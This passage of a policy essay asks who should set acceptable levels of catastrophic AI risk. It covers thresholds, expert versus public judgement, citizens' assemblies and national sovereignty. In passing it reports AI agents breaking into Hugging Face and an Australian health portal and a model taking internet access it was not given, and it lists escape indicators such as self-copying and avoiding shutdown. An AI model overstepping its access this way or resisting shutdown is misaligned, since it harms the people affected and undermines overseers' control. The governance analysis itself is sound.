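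A limit on the risk to each individual does not limit the total risk to society, so HSE considered "societal risk" separately by comparing reactors with other possible disasters. The designers of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from floods, had to keep the chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE took this as roughly the highest chance of a major disaster that society would tolerate, and added that people might reasonably demand more safety where they could choose whether to take the risk at all.

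Limits of this kind vary between countries and industries. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. A developer free to choose which industry to copy could therefore pick a limit 100,000 times looser than the strictest one.

The Dutch nuclear rule becomes much stricter as accidents get larger. For an accident that kills 10 × *N* people, the highest acceptable annual probability is

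10^−5 / *N*^2.

The formula allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths but only 1 in a billion for 1,000. Extended to 8.3 billion deaths, it would allow a chance of about 1 in 70,000 billion billion. No test or forecast could show that an AI system met such a limit, so applying the formula would amount to a ban.

Extinction also differs from a very large number of separate deaths. If AI killed 830,000 people a year in separate accidents, investigators could study them and governments could tighten the rules. An annual extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 would give regulators no accidents to learn from, yet it would add up to about 1% over a century. A death count also leaves out what else would be lost, such as every language and institution.

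The British duty to reduce risk where practicable may transfer better to AI than the numerical limits do, but it would be extremely demanding. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, values preventing one death at about £1 million. At that value, reducing the annual chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth £8.3 billion a year, counting only people now alive.

Regulators also have to decide whose risks to add together. HSE recognised that the relevant danger comes from a whole family of reactors, not one plant. If twelve AI companies each imposed a separate 1 in 10,000 risk, the total would be about 1 in 830. To keep the total at 1 in 10,000, each company could impose a risk of only about 1 in 120,000, and someone would have to decide whether newcomers got a share. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies count only the risk they add to what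 their rivals will create, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Finally, engineers know much more about how reactors and aircraft fail than about how AI systems do. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports on a workshop held with the UK AI Security Institute during the 2025 AI Action Summit. Participants stressed the lack of data on past AI incidents and the huge range of uses for the same system. Some replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began discussing thresholds. That is a good reason to start discussing them for AI, but early nuclear regulators could at least estimate how often pumps and valves broke down.

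### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose three steps. First, regulators define a risk threshold, or companies do if regulators have not. Experts then build a risk model that traces the paths from an AI system's abilities to the harm. Finally, they use the model to identify the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back below it.

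A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that the public will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 annual chance that AI help leads to a biological attack with mass casualties. Let *a* be the number of capable groups that attempt such an attack each year, *g* the chance that a group gets past the model's safeguards, and *d* the amount by which the model's help raises the group's chance of success. The added annual risk is approximately

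*a* × *g* × *d*.

If one group makes an attempt every ten years and the safeguards stop nine groups in ten, the model may raise a group's chance of success by at most one percentage point. Without safeguards, the limit is 0.1 percentage points. The developer then needs a test that indicates *d*, such as one comparing how well novices plan laboratory work with and without the model. The capability threshold is the test result that corresponds to an increase of one percentage point.

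The public chose only the risk limit of 1 in 10,000. Experts supplied everything else, and their mistakes can allow more risk than the public accepted. If an attempt happens every year, more often than the experts assumed, the same capability threshold allows a risk of 1 in 1,000, which four of the seven groups in the earlier example would reject. Nobody would notice the mistake by looking at the threshold, because it would still look like an ordinary test score.

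For this reason, Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, at least until risk estimates become more reliable. Expert judgement and the principles of safe design should also inform capability thresholds. A company might estimate that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still leave it unchanged, because the capability is very beneficial or the estimate seems wrong.

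This caution is sensible, but it lets a company set the public's judgement aside. Requiring the company to publish its reasons would help, as would giving a regulator the final decision. Koessler and colleagues themselves consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds, since companies do not bear most of the harm.

A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. One remedy is to divide the estimate among independent assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor could judge how much the model helps with the initial idea, another with obtaining the materials, and others with the later stages. Pushing the total below the threshold is harder when no single assessor controls it.

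### What later work has changed

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, only three companies had published capability thresholds, the last step of the process. Many more have since adopted them, but none of the companies that Stelling and colleagues examined has the explicit risk threshold that should justify its capability thresholds.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also questions whether a risk estimate can be compared with a threshold at all, because estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span a very broad range. If experts put the risk from a model anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 does not settle whether the company may release it. The paper recommends a margin of safety for such uncertainty and deliberation among many kinds of stakeholders.

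The public could also set the size of the margin, which is another value judgement. An assembly could decide whether a model must stay below the threshold on the experts' average estimate or on their most pessimistic credible one. That choice may matter more than the threshold itself, because in this example the experts' highest estimate of the risk is 10,000 times their lowest.

Raman and colleagues also count harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption as intolerable risks, alongside dangerous capabilities. A limit on the probability of mass death would not cover these harms, so an assembly that cared about them would have to set other limits.

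Capability thresholds are also less stable than they look. Ziosi and colleagues note that what a frontier system can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A model could pass a test in March and fail it in June because someone gave it access to laboratory software. A rule therefore has to require new tests when the tools change, not only when a company trains a new model.

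### What happens when a model crosses the line

A threshold has no effect unless a rule attaches a consequence to it. The simplest consequence is that the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it continues. Koessler and colleagues list several others. The company might have to inform its board or a regulator, who could have a veto, or run further tests with outside evaluators. Some of these options suit uncertain estimates better than an automatic ban does, because a company whose risk was overestimated would face more scrutiny instead of a ban.

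Regulators can combine two thresholds, as in British nuclear safety. Suppose an assembly chose thresholds of 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. If the risk were below the lower threshold, a company could proceed normally. Between the two, it would have to show a regulator that the cost of further safeguards would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Above the higher threshold, it could not train or release the model, regardless of what would be lost by waiting. Deciding who must prove that a threshold is met matters as much as choosing the figures. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, governments commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to demonstrate that they meet it, whereas AI companies mostly do both themselves.

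The public can also choose a regulatory response without choosing a number. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in southern England, and the government considered licensing companies that ran such activities. As HSE recounts, the consultation document acknowledged that few people had died in the past and that Britain normally reserved licensing for dangers such as explosives and nuclear plants. Respondents wanted licensing anyway, and the rules took effect in 1996. An assembly on AI could similarly require a licence for every frontier model, even those with an estimated risk below the threshold.

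## The objection that only experts can judge

Turning a public limit on risk into a test for AI models requires experts at almost every step, so a critic may ask why the experts shouldn't choose the limit as well. Most people cannot assess a frontier model. Judging whether it makes a biological attack more likely requires knowing which laboratory steps novices usually fail at and whether the developer tested the model on those steps. An assembly member will not learn this from a few days of briefings.

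Some of the evidence is also too dangerous to share. If evaluators discover that a model can solve a problem that has stopped earlier attackers, future attackers would learn from a public hearing what to ask the model.

Incidents can also unfold faster than an assembly can deliberate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. The Global Assembly on climate change deliberated for 11 weeks, not counting recruitment. The critic concludes that if a mistaken threshold could kill people, it is reckless to leave the decision to people who do not understand the danger, even if a fair lottery chose them.

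### A right to competent decisions

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that this worry is about justice. Under his competence principle, it is unjust to use force to take people's life, liberty or property, or to alter their prospects significantly, on the basis of an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. He imagines one jury that convicts a defendant after ignoring the trial, another that relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that no government should enforce these verdicts, even if the defendant is guilty, because the jurors exposed him to an undue risk.

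Voters also hold power over other people, so Brennan would let only competent citizens vote. This is a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, describes another version, in which an "epistocratic council" could veto any democratic decision. A council of AI experts could veto a threshold that an assembly had chosen in the same way.

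Brennan's argument works better against polls than against assemblies. Respondents to a poll on superintelligence may have only a few lines of background, which no court would accept as a basis for convicting someone. But courts choose jurors at random from ordinary adults, who become competent to decide a case by hearing the evidence. A citizens' assembly works in much the same way. The competence principle therefore rules out a careless assembly, but not every decision by non-experts.

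The principle also counts against AI companies. Brennan notes that American courts disqualify jurors for bias as well as incompetence. A judge would dismiss a juror whose savings depended on the verdict, and many employees of AI companies own shares that could lose value if a release is delayed.

### Knowing better and having authority

According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a philosophy blog, the philosopher David Estlund divides the case for experts into three claims: that some political questions have correct answers, that some citizens know more of those answers than others, and that their knowledge justifies giving them authority. He accepts the first two but rejects the third. In Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

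A surgeon may know that a patient needs an operation, but she still needs the patient's consent. Estlund points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that most people have never consented to their government. Its authority must therefore have some other basis, and expertise alone does not provide one. Most people have not consented to the authority of AI companies either, and expertise alone does not give the companies that authority.

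Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification that no reasonable point of view would reject. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), he applies this test to John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated citizens extra votes. He grants that a well-educated population tends to govern itself more wisely. But educated people may also share biases of race or class that could cancel out the benefits of their education. Estlund calls this the demographic objection.

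AI experts are open to the same objection, because a vote among developers or safety researchers would partly reflect who had chosen that work. People who think nobody should build advanced AI seldom build it for a living, and people who fear it may be more likely to become safety researchers.

Estlund's critics reply that his standard is too demanding. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around too, even when they do not know better. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that they do, and said that some bosses are legitimate, but not merely because they know best. Caplan wrote in Cato Unbound that he still preferred "because I know best" to "because there are more of us", and suspected that the test of general acceptability came close to assuming the value of democracy. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan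 argues that Estlund's objections to epistocracy would also defeat democracy and every other plausible form of government.

Brennan avoids the question of why experts should have authority. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he claims only that ignorance or unreasonableness about politics justifies denying people authority over others. That principle doesn't establish who should set a safety threshold. It might even disqualify many AI researchers, who understand machine learning but may know little about pandemics or about what people in other countries would accept.

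Disagreement among experts creates another difficulty. Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* (2016) that obeying an expert helps people only if it is easier than weighing the reasons themselves. He thinks citizens in a society with many different outlooks either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert gains authority over everyone. Estlund and Viehoff give good reasons to deny AI experts the final word, but their arguments do not justify an assembly in ignoring what the experts know.

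### Aims for citizens, means for experts

Thomas Christiano's *The Rule of the Many* (1996) offers a compromise in which citizens choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, and legislators, officials and experts work out how to achieve those aims. Passengers can similarly choose a ship's destination without knowing how to steer. An assembly could decide that avoiding a catastrophe matters more than getting new medicines two years sooner, and leave engineers to find the least burdensome safeguards.

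Experts might use their technical advice to promote their own aims. In a 2012 essay on experts and citizens, Christiano answers that people with partial expertise, such as legislators' staff, can understand specialists well enough to check them. He also treats expert opinion as a filter that excludes policies based on theories no competent expert would defend. This filter would prevent an assembly from assuming that AI systems cannot write software, but it would not settle disputes among experts.

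Even if citizens choose the aims, they may not need an assembly to do so. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation does not answer a real demand for legitimacy, overlaps with existing institutions and uses resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also considers it morally short-sighted and the wrong response to the injustices that prompt calls for it. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

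Himmelreich writes about AI in general, and some of his objections are weaker for catastrophic risk. Someone exposed to a deadly danger has a stronger claim to a justification than someone who dislikes the songs an algorithm recommends. Public input on risk tolerance would also duplicate little, because companies still largely set their own thresholds. His worry about resources is harder to answer, since weeks of deliberation are hardest on people with little free time.

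*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) raises a similar concern about the burden on citizens and favours indirect democratic oversight, but suggests that AI could help people contest decisions and deliberate together. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but consider eight common arguments against it to be misconceptions. Himmelreich's alternative is compatible with an assembly on safety thresholds, because a regulator answerable to a legislature could set the thresholds after hearing the assembly's recommendations.

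In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue for much more public control. They criticise researchers who study threats to humanity's survival for using definitions that contain values most people do not share. Bostrom's influential definition of "existential catastrophe", for example, includes permanently failing to reach technological maturity. By this definition, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as a catastrophe. An expert using it could tell an assembly that a permanent ban on AI carried a high existential risk, and the members might not realise that this risk included futures they would welcome.

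Cremer and Kemp argue that humanity's future is a shared project, that diverse groups reason better, and that democracies restrain extreme policies. They want deliberative assemblies, and then a wider group of citizens, to approve proposals for reducing existential risk.

Their claim about diversity relies partly on the work of Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in 2004 that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. The proof assumes that whenever the group is stuck on an imperfect answer, at least one member can improve it. This is plausible when an assembly discusses what people value. But 1,000 people who know no virology will not find the error in a virologist's calculation just because they have different backgrounds.

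### Lay and expert estimates of the danger

Lay people and experts can seem to disagree about facts when they are using the same word differently. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. Lay people could also estimate annual deaths fairly well, but their idea of "risk" gave more weight to features such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations.

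Researchers have asked about AI in terms of probability, which removes some of this ambiguity. The questions in the table differ in important ways, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Group | What AI might cause | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2023 | Extinction by 2100 | 15% | 26% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
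| Audience at Harvard before a talk, 2026 | The same, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 50% | 50.5% |
| The same audience after the talk | The same, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 70% | 56.9% |

The figures for American adults come from an online poll of 2,407 people by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023), which adjusted the results to match the population. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would choose exactly zero, so a headline saying that the public puts the risk at 26% would be misleading.

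The form of the question also seems to matter. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey offered answers in words instead of percentages, and an estimated 66% of Americans considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". The two questions were not identical, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a respondent's percentage as a settled estimate.

How people vote raises a similar doubt. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a national poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Of those polled, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues, and only about 2% did both.

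The claim that the other 25% "don't care" is too strong. A voter might put housing and health care first because she thinks politicians can do more about them. Still, someone who expected AI to kill everyone would probably rank it above housing. These answers would be a poor basis for estimating the risk. But neither poll included a question about how much risk would be acceptable, so the answers do not show that the public cannot judge that.

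AI researchers also disagree widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites the 2023 survey in the table, in which 1,321 researchers answered the question about extinction or disempowerment. Their mean estimate is more than three times the median because some researchers gave much higher estimates than most.

A newer survey, which covers beliefs rather than probabilities, helps explain the disagreement. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in AI and received 111 responses. Respondents fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw future AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally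 overstate these risks.

Field found that 63% of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts knew the least about such safety concepts, while the most concerned were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

Learning about safety may make experts worried, but people who are already worried may also choose to study it. Only about ten of the survey's respondents were safety researchers, and most came from a fellowship that Field belonged to. The survey is better evidence that expertise on AI risk is split between groups who know different things, which makes it harder to say whose judgement should replace the public's.

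### What people learn by deliberating

Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that political participation and deliberation tend to make people more irrational, biased and mean. If this is true of assemblies, giving members more time to deliberate could make their decisions worse.

An experiment suggests that people can learn facts through deliberation. Kevin Esterling, Michael Neblo and David Lazer reported in 2011 on online discussions of immigration policy between members of the United States Congress and their constituents. The researchers randomly assigned some constituents to read background material and join a discussion, some only to read the material, and others to do neither. Those invited to the discussions learned more about the policy, mainly because they paid more attention to the subject outside the experiment. People who knew little about politics beforehand learned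 as much as those who knew a lot.

Because participants were randomly assigned, it is unlikely that they were more interested in the subject to begin with. But the researchers asked about facts with known answers. Someone who can learn how many immigrants lack legal status may still be unable to judge the probability of human extinction, and it is not clear that anyone can judge it reliably.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 shows why organisers should measure knowledge separately from opinion. Soares, who argues for a halt, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that training on human writing may help language models understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares then compared the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey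 both before and after the event.

The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The mean rose by about six points. Of the 89 respondents, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The two groups had similar views before the event and differed only afterward. People also became more confident in their answers, especially the newcomers.

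The survey respondents had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and there was no comparison group. Soares was also a co-author of the study. The survey did not test what people had learned, so it cannot show whether the newcomers had become better informed or had accepted the only case they heard at length. An assembly chosen by lottery would probably be easier to influence than this audience, because nearly half of the audience already knew a great deal about the subject or considered themselves experts.

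An assembly could invite both Soares and someone who thinks the danger is small to speak. To measure each speaker's influence, organisers could randomly split members into groups that heard the speakers in different orders. If one group still rated the risk much higher than another after hearing everyone, the order would probably be part of the reason.

### Four tasks instead of one

An August 2026 proposal separates four tasks that people often group together as AI governance. Citizens' assemblies are well suited to two of them but need to leave much of the rest to specialists and officials.

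| Task | What citizens could do | Who else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stating values | Decide what matters and how much risk is acceptable | Experts to explain the options |
| Diagnosing an incident | Set general standards for the investigation | Technical investigators |
| Responding to an emergency | Set limits on emergency powers in advance | Officials who can act immediately |
| Reviewing conduct | Judge whether institutions respected the agreed limits | Investigators to establish the facts |

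The French citizens' convention on climate illustrates the first task. Its members received a target for cutting emissions, discussed how to share the burden fairly, and proposed specific policies. An AI assembly could similarly weigh the benefits of faster development against the risk of catastrophe.

Diagnosing a problem with a model requires specialised knowledge and a quick answer, and some of the evidence may be dangerous to share. If a model escaped its restrictions and engineers had to stop it the same afternoon, an assembly that needed two months to learn how it escaped would not help them.

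The proposal for emergencies answers the objection about speed by having the public decide in advance. An assembly might allow a regulator to suspend a training run for up to 30 days if the danger was continuing and the regulator published its reasons. The regulator could then act within hours, but it would need new authority to extend the suspension.

Cremer and Kemp give a reason to set such limits in advance. They warn that governments often use emergencies to escape normal democratic checks, and that a threat of extinction would be an especially powerful excuse. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers accounted for the severity of the disaster. This undermines the assumption that stronger powers always make people safer, though it doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths,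 because badly prepared governments may rely on them more.

Reviewing what happened is closer to a jury's work. In American medical negligence trials, jurors without medical training hear experts for both sides and then decide whether the doctor acted properly. An assembly could decide in the same way whether a company had released a model too early.

Secret evidence makes such a review harder but not impossible. In national security cases, British courts can hear some evidence in private, and officials can run background checks on jurors. An AI assembly could likewise choose a few members by lottery to examine sensitive findings and report their conclusions to the rest. Everyone else would have to trust those members, and background checks might exclude people whose views the assembly needed to hear.

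The division of tasks is weakest where an expert's diagnosis decides whether the public's rule applies. One engineer might describe the OpenAI model's internet access in September as a faulty setting that the company could fix in a day. Another might see a model taking access that nobody had given it, and call for a longer halt. If the assembly had authorised a suspension only for "loss of control", the regulator's power to act would depend on which description was used.

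A rule tied to an observable event would leave less room for argument. For example, an assembly could require a halt whenever a model gained internet access without permission, whatever the cause. Such a rule would sometimes stop work over a harmless mistake, and citizens could decide whether to accept that.

### When experts disagree about the probability

Both Christiano's compromise and the separation of tasks work best when experts can tell the public how large the risk is. For AI, experts often cannot agree on this even after long discussion. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 forecasters and experts tried to find out why they disagreed. The sceptical group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned group at 20%.

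Suppose that an assembly will accept a risk of at most 1% over this period. The sceptics' estimate would allow development and the concerned group's would forbid it. If the assembly averages the two estimates, it has to decide how much weight to give each group. With a weight of *w* on the sceptics, the average falls below the limit only when

0.12*w* + 20(1 − *w*) < 1.

This requires *w* to be above about 0.96, so the assembly would have to be almost certain that the sceptics were right before it allowed development. If it used the lower estimate alone, it could allow development immediately. Members who agreed about the acceptable risk could therefore reach opposite decisions.

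The choice of an average can matter as much as the choice of experts. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median risk estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a 10% limit would permit development if applied to the median and prohibit it if applied to the mean. Statisticians cannot prove that society should ignore the worried minority whose high estimates raise the mean.

Philosophers have debated a more general version of this problem. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements because they must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, and the right standard depends on how serious a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. This works well for weather forecasts, because people can trust a forecaster's numbers if it rains on about 30 of the 100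 days for which she predicted a 30% chance. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way.

Lay people can still judge some things about experts. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests looking at how well they answer objections, whether other experts agree with them, and their credentials, possible biases and track records. An assembly could ask an AI company's adviser about his shares, or compare a safety researcher's earlier predictions with what happened. But agreement among experts is weak evidence if they all learned the same view from one another, and someone who has predicted test scores well may still judge the risk of extinction badly.

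Facts and values can be only partly separated. Experts can tell an assembly what a model did in a test and calculate what follows from an assumption about the risk. When credible experts make different assumptions, the assembly has to decide how cautious to be, and it first needs to see the result under each assumption.

An assembly could also make its threshold depend on future evidence. The participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* looked for events before 2030 that might change their minds, such as independent evaluators finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. An assembly could set a looser limit for now and a stricter one to apply after such a finding. Members would not have to decide today whether the sceptics or the concerned group were right, though they would still need to choose evaluators whom both groups trusted.

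## The objection from national sovereignty

Even if citizens and experts agreed on a safety threshold, a global assembly could not make a company in San Francisco obey it. The company is subject to the laws of California and the United States, and some critics think this is how it should be. Some argue that only a state has authority over the companies on its territory. Others argue that democracy needs a shared people and shared institutions, which the world does not have.

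International law supports the first version. The United Nations Charter of 1945 treats all member states as equally sovereign and bars the UN from intervening in matters that are essentially domestic. Licensing a data centre in Texas looks like one of those matters.

The objection also has a moral basis. If American regulators choose a bad threshold, American voters can remove the politicians who appointed them, but they could not remove a global assembly. An assembly that could halt an American industry without answering to Americans would have the kind of arbitrary power that Pettit calls domination.

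States may have less control over AI companies in practice than in law. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people. Patel and Wilson complain that national AI regulation mostly reacts to harm. If they are right, states have already lost some of the control that the objection is meant to protect. But a government can still send police to close a data centre, which no global body can do.

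### Danger that crosses borders

The usual reply is that the right to govern your own territory does not include a right to endanger people outside it. In the classic case, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. Canada had to pay compensation for the damage the private company had caused, and the tribunal set limits on the smelter's emissions.

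Courts have since extended this "no-harm rule". In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to two British warships from mines in its waters, because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. In July 2025 the court advised that states also have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, even though many countries cause that harm together.

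VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Under the no-harm rule, Australia's complaint would be against the United States, for failing to take reasonable care over a company on its territory. A global body could work the same way without any authority over OpenAI. It could find that the American government had neglected its duty and let that government choose the remedy.

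The rule is of little use against extinction unless it covers risk as well as damage, because nobody could bring a claim afterwards. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles on preventing harm across borders. They cover activities with a "low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which describes the worry about frontier AI well. The host state must assess the risk, notify the states that might suffer and consult them. If they still disagree, the host state may let the activity go ahead as long as it takes their interests into account.

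The articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. They clearly cover an explosion at a chemical plant, but it is much less clear that they cover a pandemic started by a criminal who had asked a chatbot for help. The no-harm rule therefore gives other states a good claim to demand reasons from the United States and China, but it does not give them a veto or let a global assembly choose the threshold.

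### A democracy without a people

The second version of the objection would apply even if every state agreed to obey a global assembly. Dahl, who had stated the all-affected principle in 1970, defended this objection in *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999). He argued that citizens of democracies already have little control over their own country's foreign policy, and would have even less over an international organisation. Such control requires rival politicians for voters to choose between, a public debate that most people can follow, and enough common identity for the losing side to accept sacrifices. Dahl saw international organisations as systems in which officials bargain with one another. He thought they might still be worth having, but warned against giving them the legitimacy of democracy.

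In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that a state owes its citizens a justification for the inequalities its laws produce, because it forces them to obey those laws and makes the laws in their name. Nagel thinks no international institution has this relationship with individuals, because governments create such institutions by bargaining. In *Democracy's Domain* (2009), Miller argues that people deliberate well only if they trust one another and share some ethical principles.

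These arguments are strongest against a world parliament with general power over matters such as taxes and schools. A body that decides only how much risk of extinction is acceptable needs less common ground, since people everywhere want to survive. But they would still disagree about what to give up for safety. If patients in India had to wait longer for new medicines because Europeans were more cautious, those patients would be making the kind of sacrifice that Dahl thought required a common identity.

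Nagel's argument weakens the case for a global body less than it first appears to. He holds that basic rights against violence, unlike rights to a fair share of income, bind everyone, even people who live under different states. A Malawian farmer's complaint that a foreign company is risking her life is much closer to a complaint about violence than to one about income. Nagel's view therefore doesn't undermine her complaint, and implies only that no legitimate global authority yet exists to hear it.

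The lack of a world demos also counts against the present arrangement. If Malawians and Americans are not one people, it is hard to see how American voters could authorise a risk to Malawians.

### A lower standard for global bodies

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that a global body can have the right to rule without being a democracy. They think the consent of states is not enough, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states may have no real choice but to agree. They also think insisting on global democracy would be a mistake, because nobody knows how to create it and people would lose the benefits of global institutions while they waited.

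Under their standard, democratic states must continue to consent to the body. The body must respect basic human rights, provide benefits that people could not get without it, and follow its own procedures. It must also publish enough information for outsiders to check its conduct and press for changes.

A global assembly with the power to suspend AI development could meet most of these conditions. Its benefit would be coordination, which states cannot achieve separately. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, so they have no obvious motive to understate what a pause by one country would achieve.

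Consent is the condition that is difficult to meet. The United States is a democracy, hosts most of the leading developers and rejects global governance of AI. Thirty other democracies cannot consent on its behalf. An assembly might therefore have legitimate authority over the states that joined it but not over the United States, whose companies it would most need to restrain. Buchanan and Keohane's standard is a better reply to Dahl than to the defenders of sovereignty.

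### Governments that do not speak for their people

The V-Dem Institute, a research group in Sweden, estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. If only the consent of democratic governments counts, these people's governments have no say over whether a global body is legitimate. The figure depends heavily on how researchers classify a few large countries. V-Dem counts India as an autocracy because of pressure on its press and opposition, although India holds competitive elections. If V-Dem counted India as a democracy, the figure would fall to about 54%.

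Leaving out autocracies altogether would not work for AI, because China has some of the leading developers. China's leaders control what happens in Chinese data centres, so any limit there needs their cooperation. But that control does not qualify them to say how much risk a teacher in Chengdu is willing to accept. A global body could therefore negotiate with governments about enforcement and ask individuals, chosen by lottery, how much risk they would accept.

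This would be hard in practice. In an assembly of 1,000 with seats allocated by population, China would have about 170 members, and its government could keep the organisers out or choose the candidates itself. Members who did take part might be afraid to contradict official policy. Secret ballots would help with voting but not with discussion. Organisers could also publish the result with and without members from countries where people cannot speak freely, so that readers could see whether including them changed it.

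Democratic governments do not always follow their citizens' views either. Voters choose between candidates on many issues at once, and the poll by The Argument found that few Americans name AI among their top two.

### What people in seven countries preferred

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked the public whether AI regulation should be national or international. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, with at least 2,000 in each, using quotas to match the population by age, gender and education. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary proposals and chose the one they preferred. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, gave authority either to governments or to technology companies, and operated either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each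 influenced people's choices.

Safety mattered most to respondents. They chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56% of the time and those that put innovation first roughly 44% of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government authority and for international regulation were about a quarter as large.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or companies | International or national |
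|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No significant difference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, by a modest margin | No significant difference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No significant difference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
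| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

People favoured international regulation everywhere except in the two countries with the leading developers. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that preferences follow a country's competitive position, as they do on trade. Another likely reason is that South Africa's parliament cannot regulate a laboratory in California, so South Africans can expect little from national rules, whereas Americans can hope that Congress will regulate it.

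This is awkward for a global threshold, since the people it would protect want international rules, but those whose governments would have to enforce it are less interested. Americans, however, were undecided rather than opposed, and had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg judge the American government's approach to be the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans. An American president who refuses any international limit cannot claim that the public demanded it. In China the sovereignty objection has more popular support, although people there may be reluctant to tell a pollster that their government should share its power.

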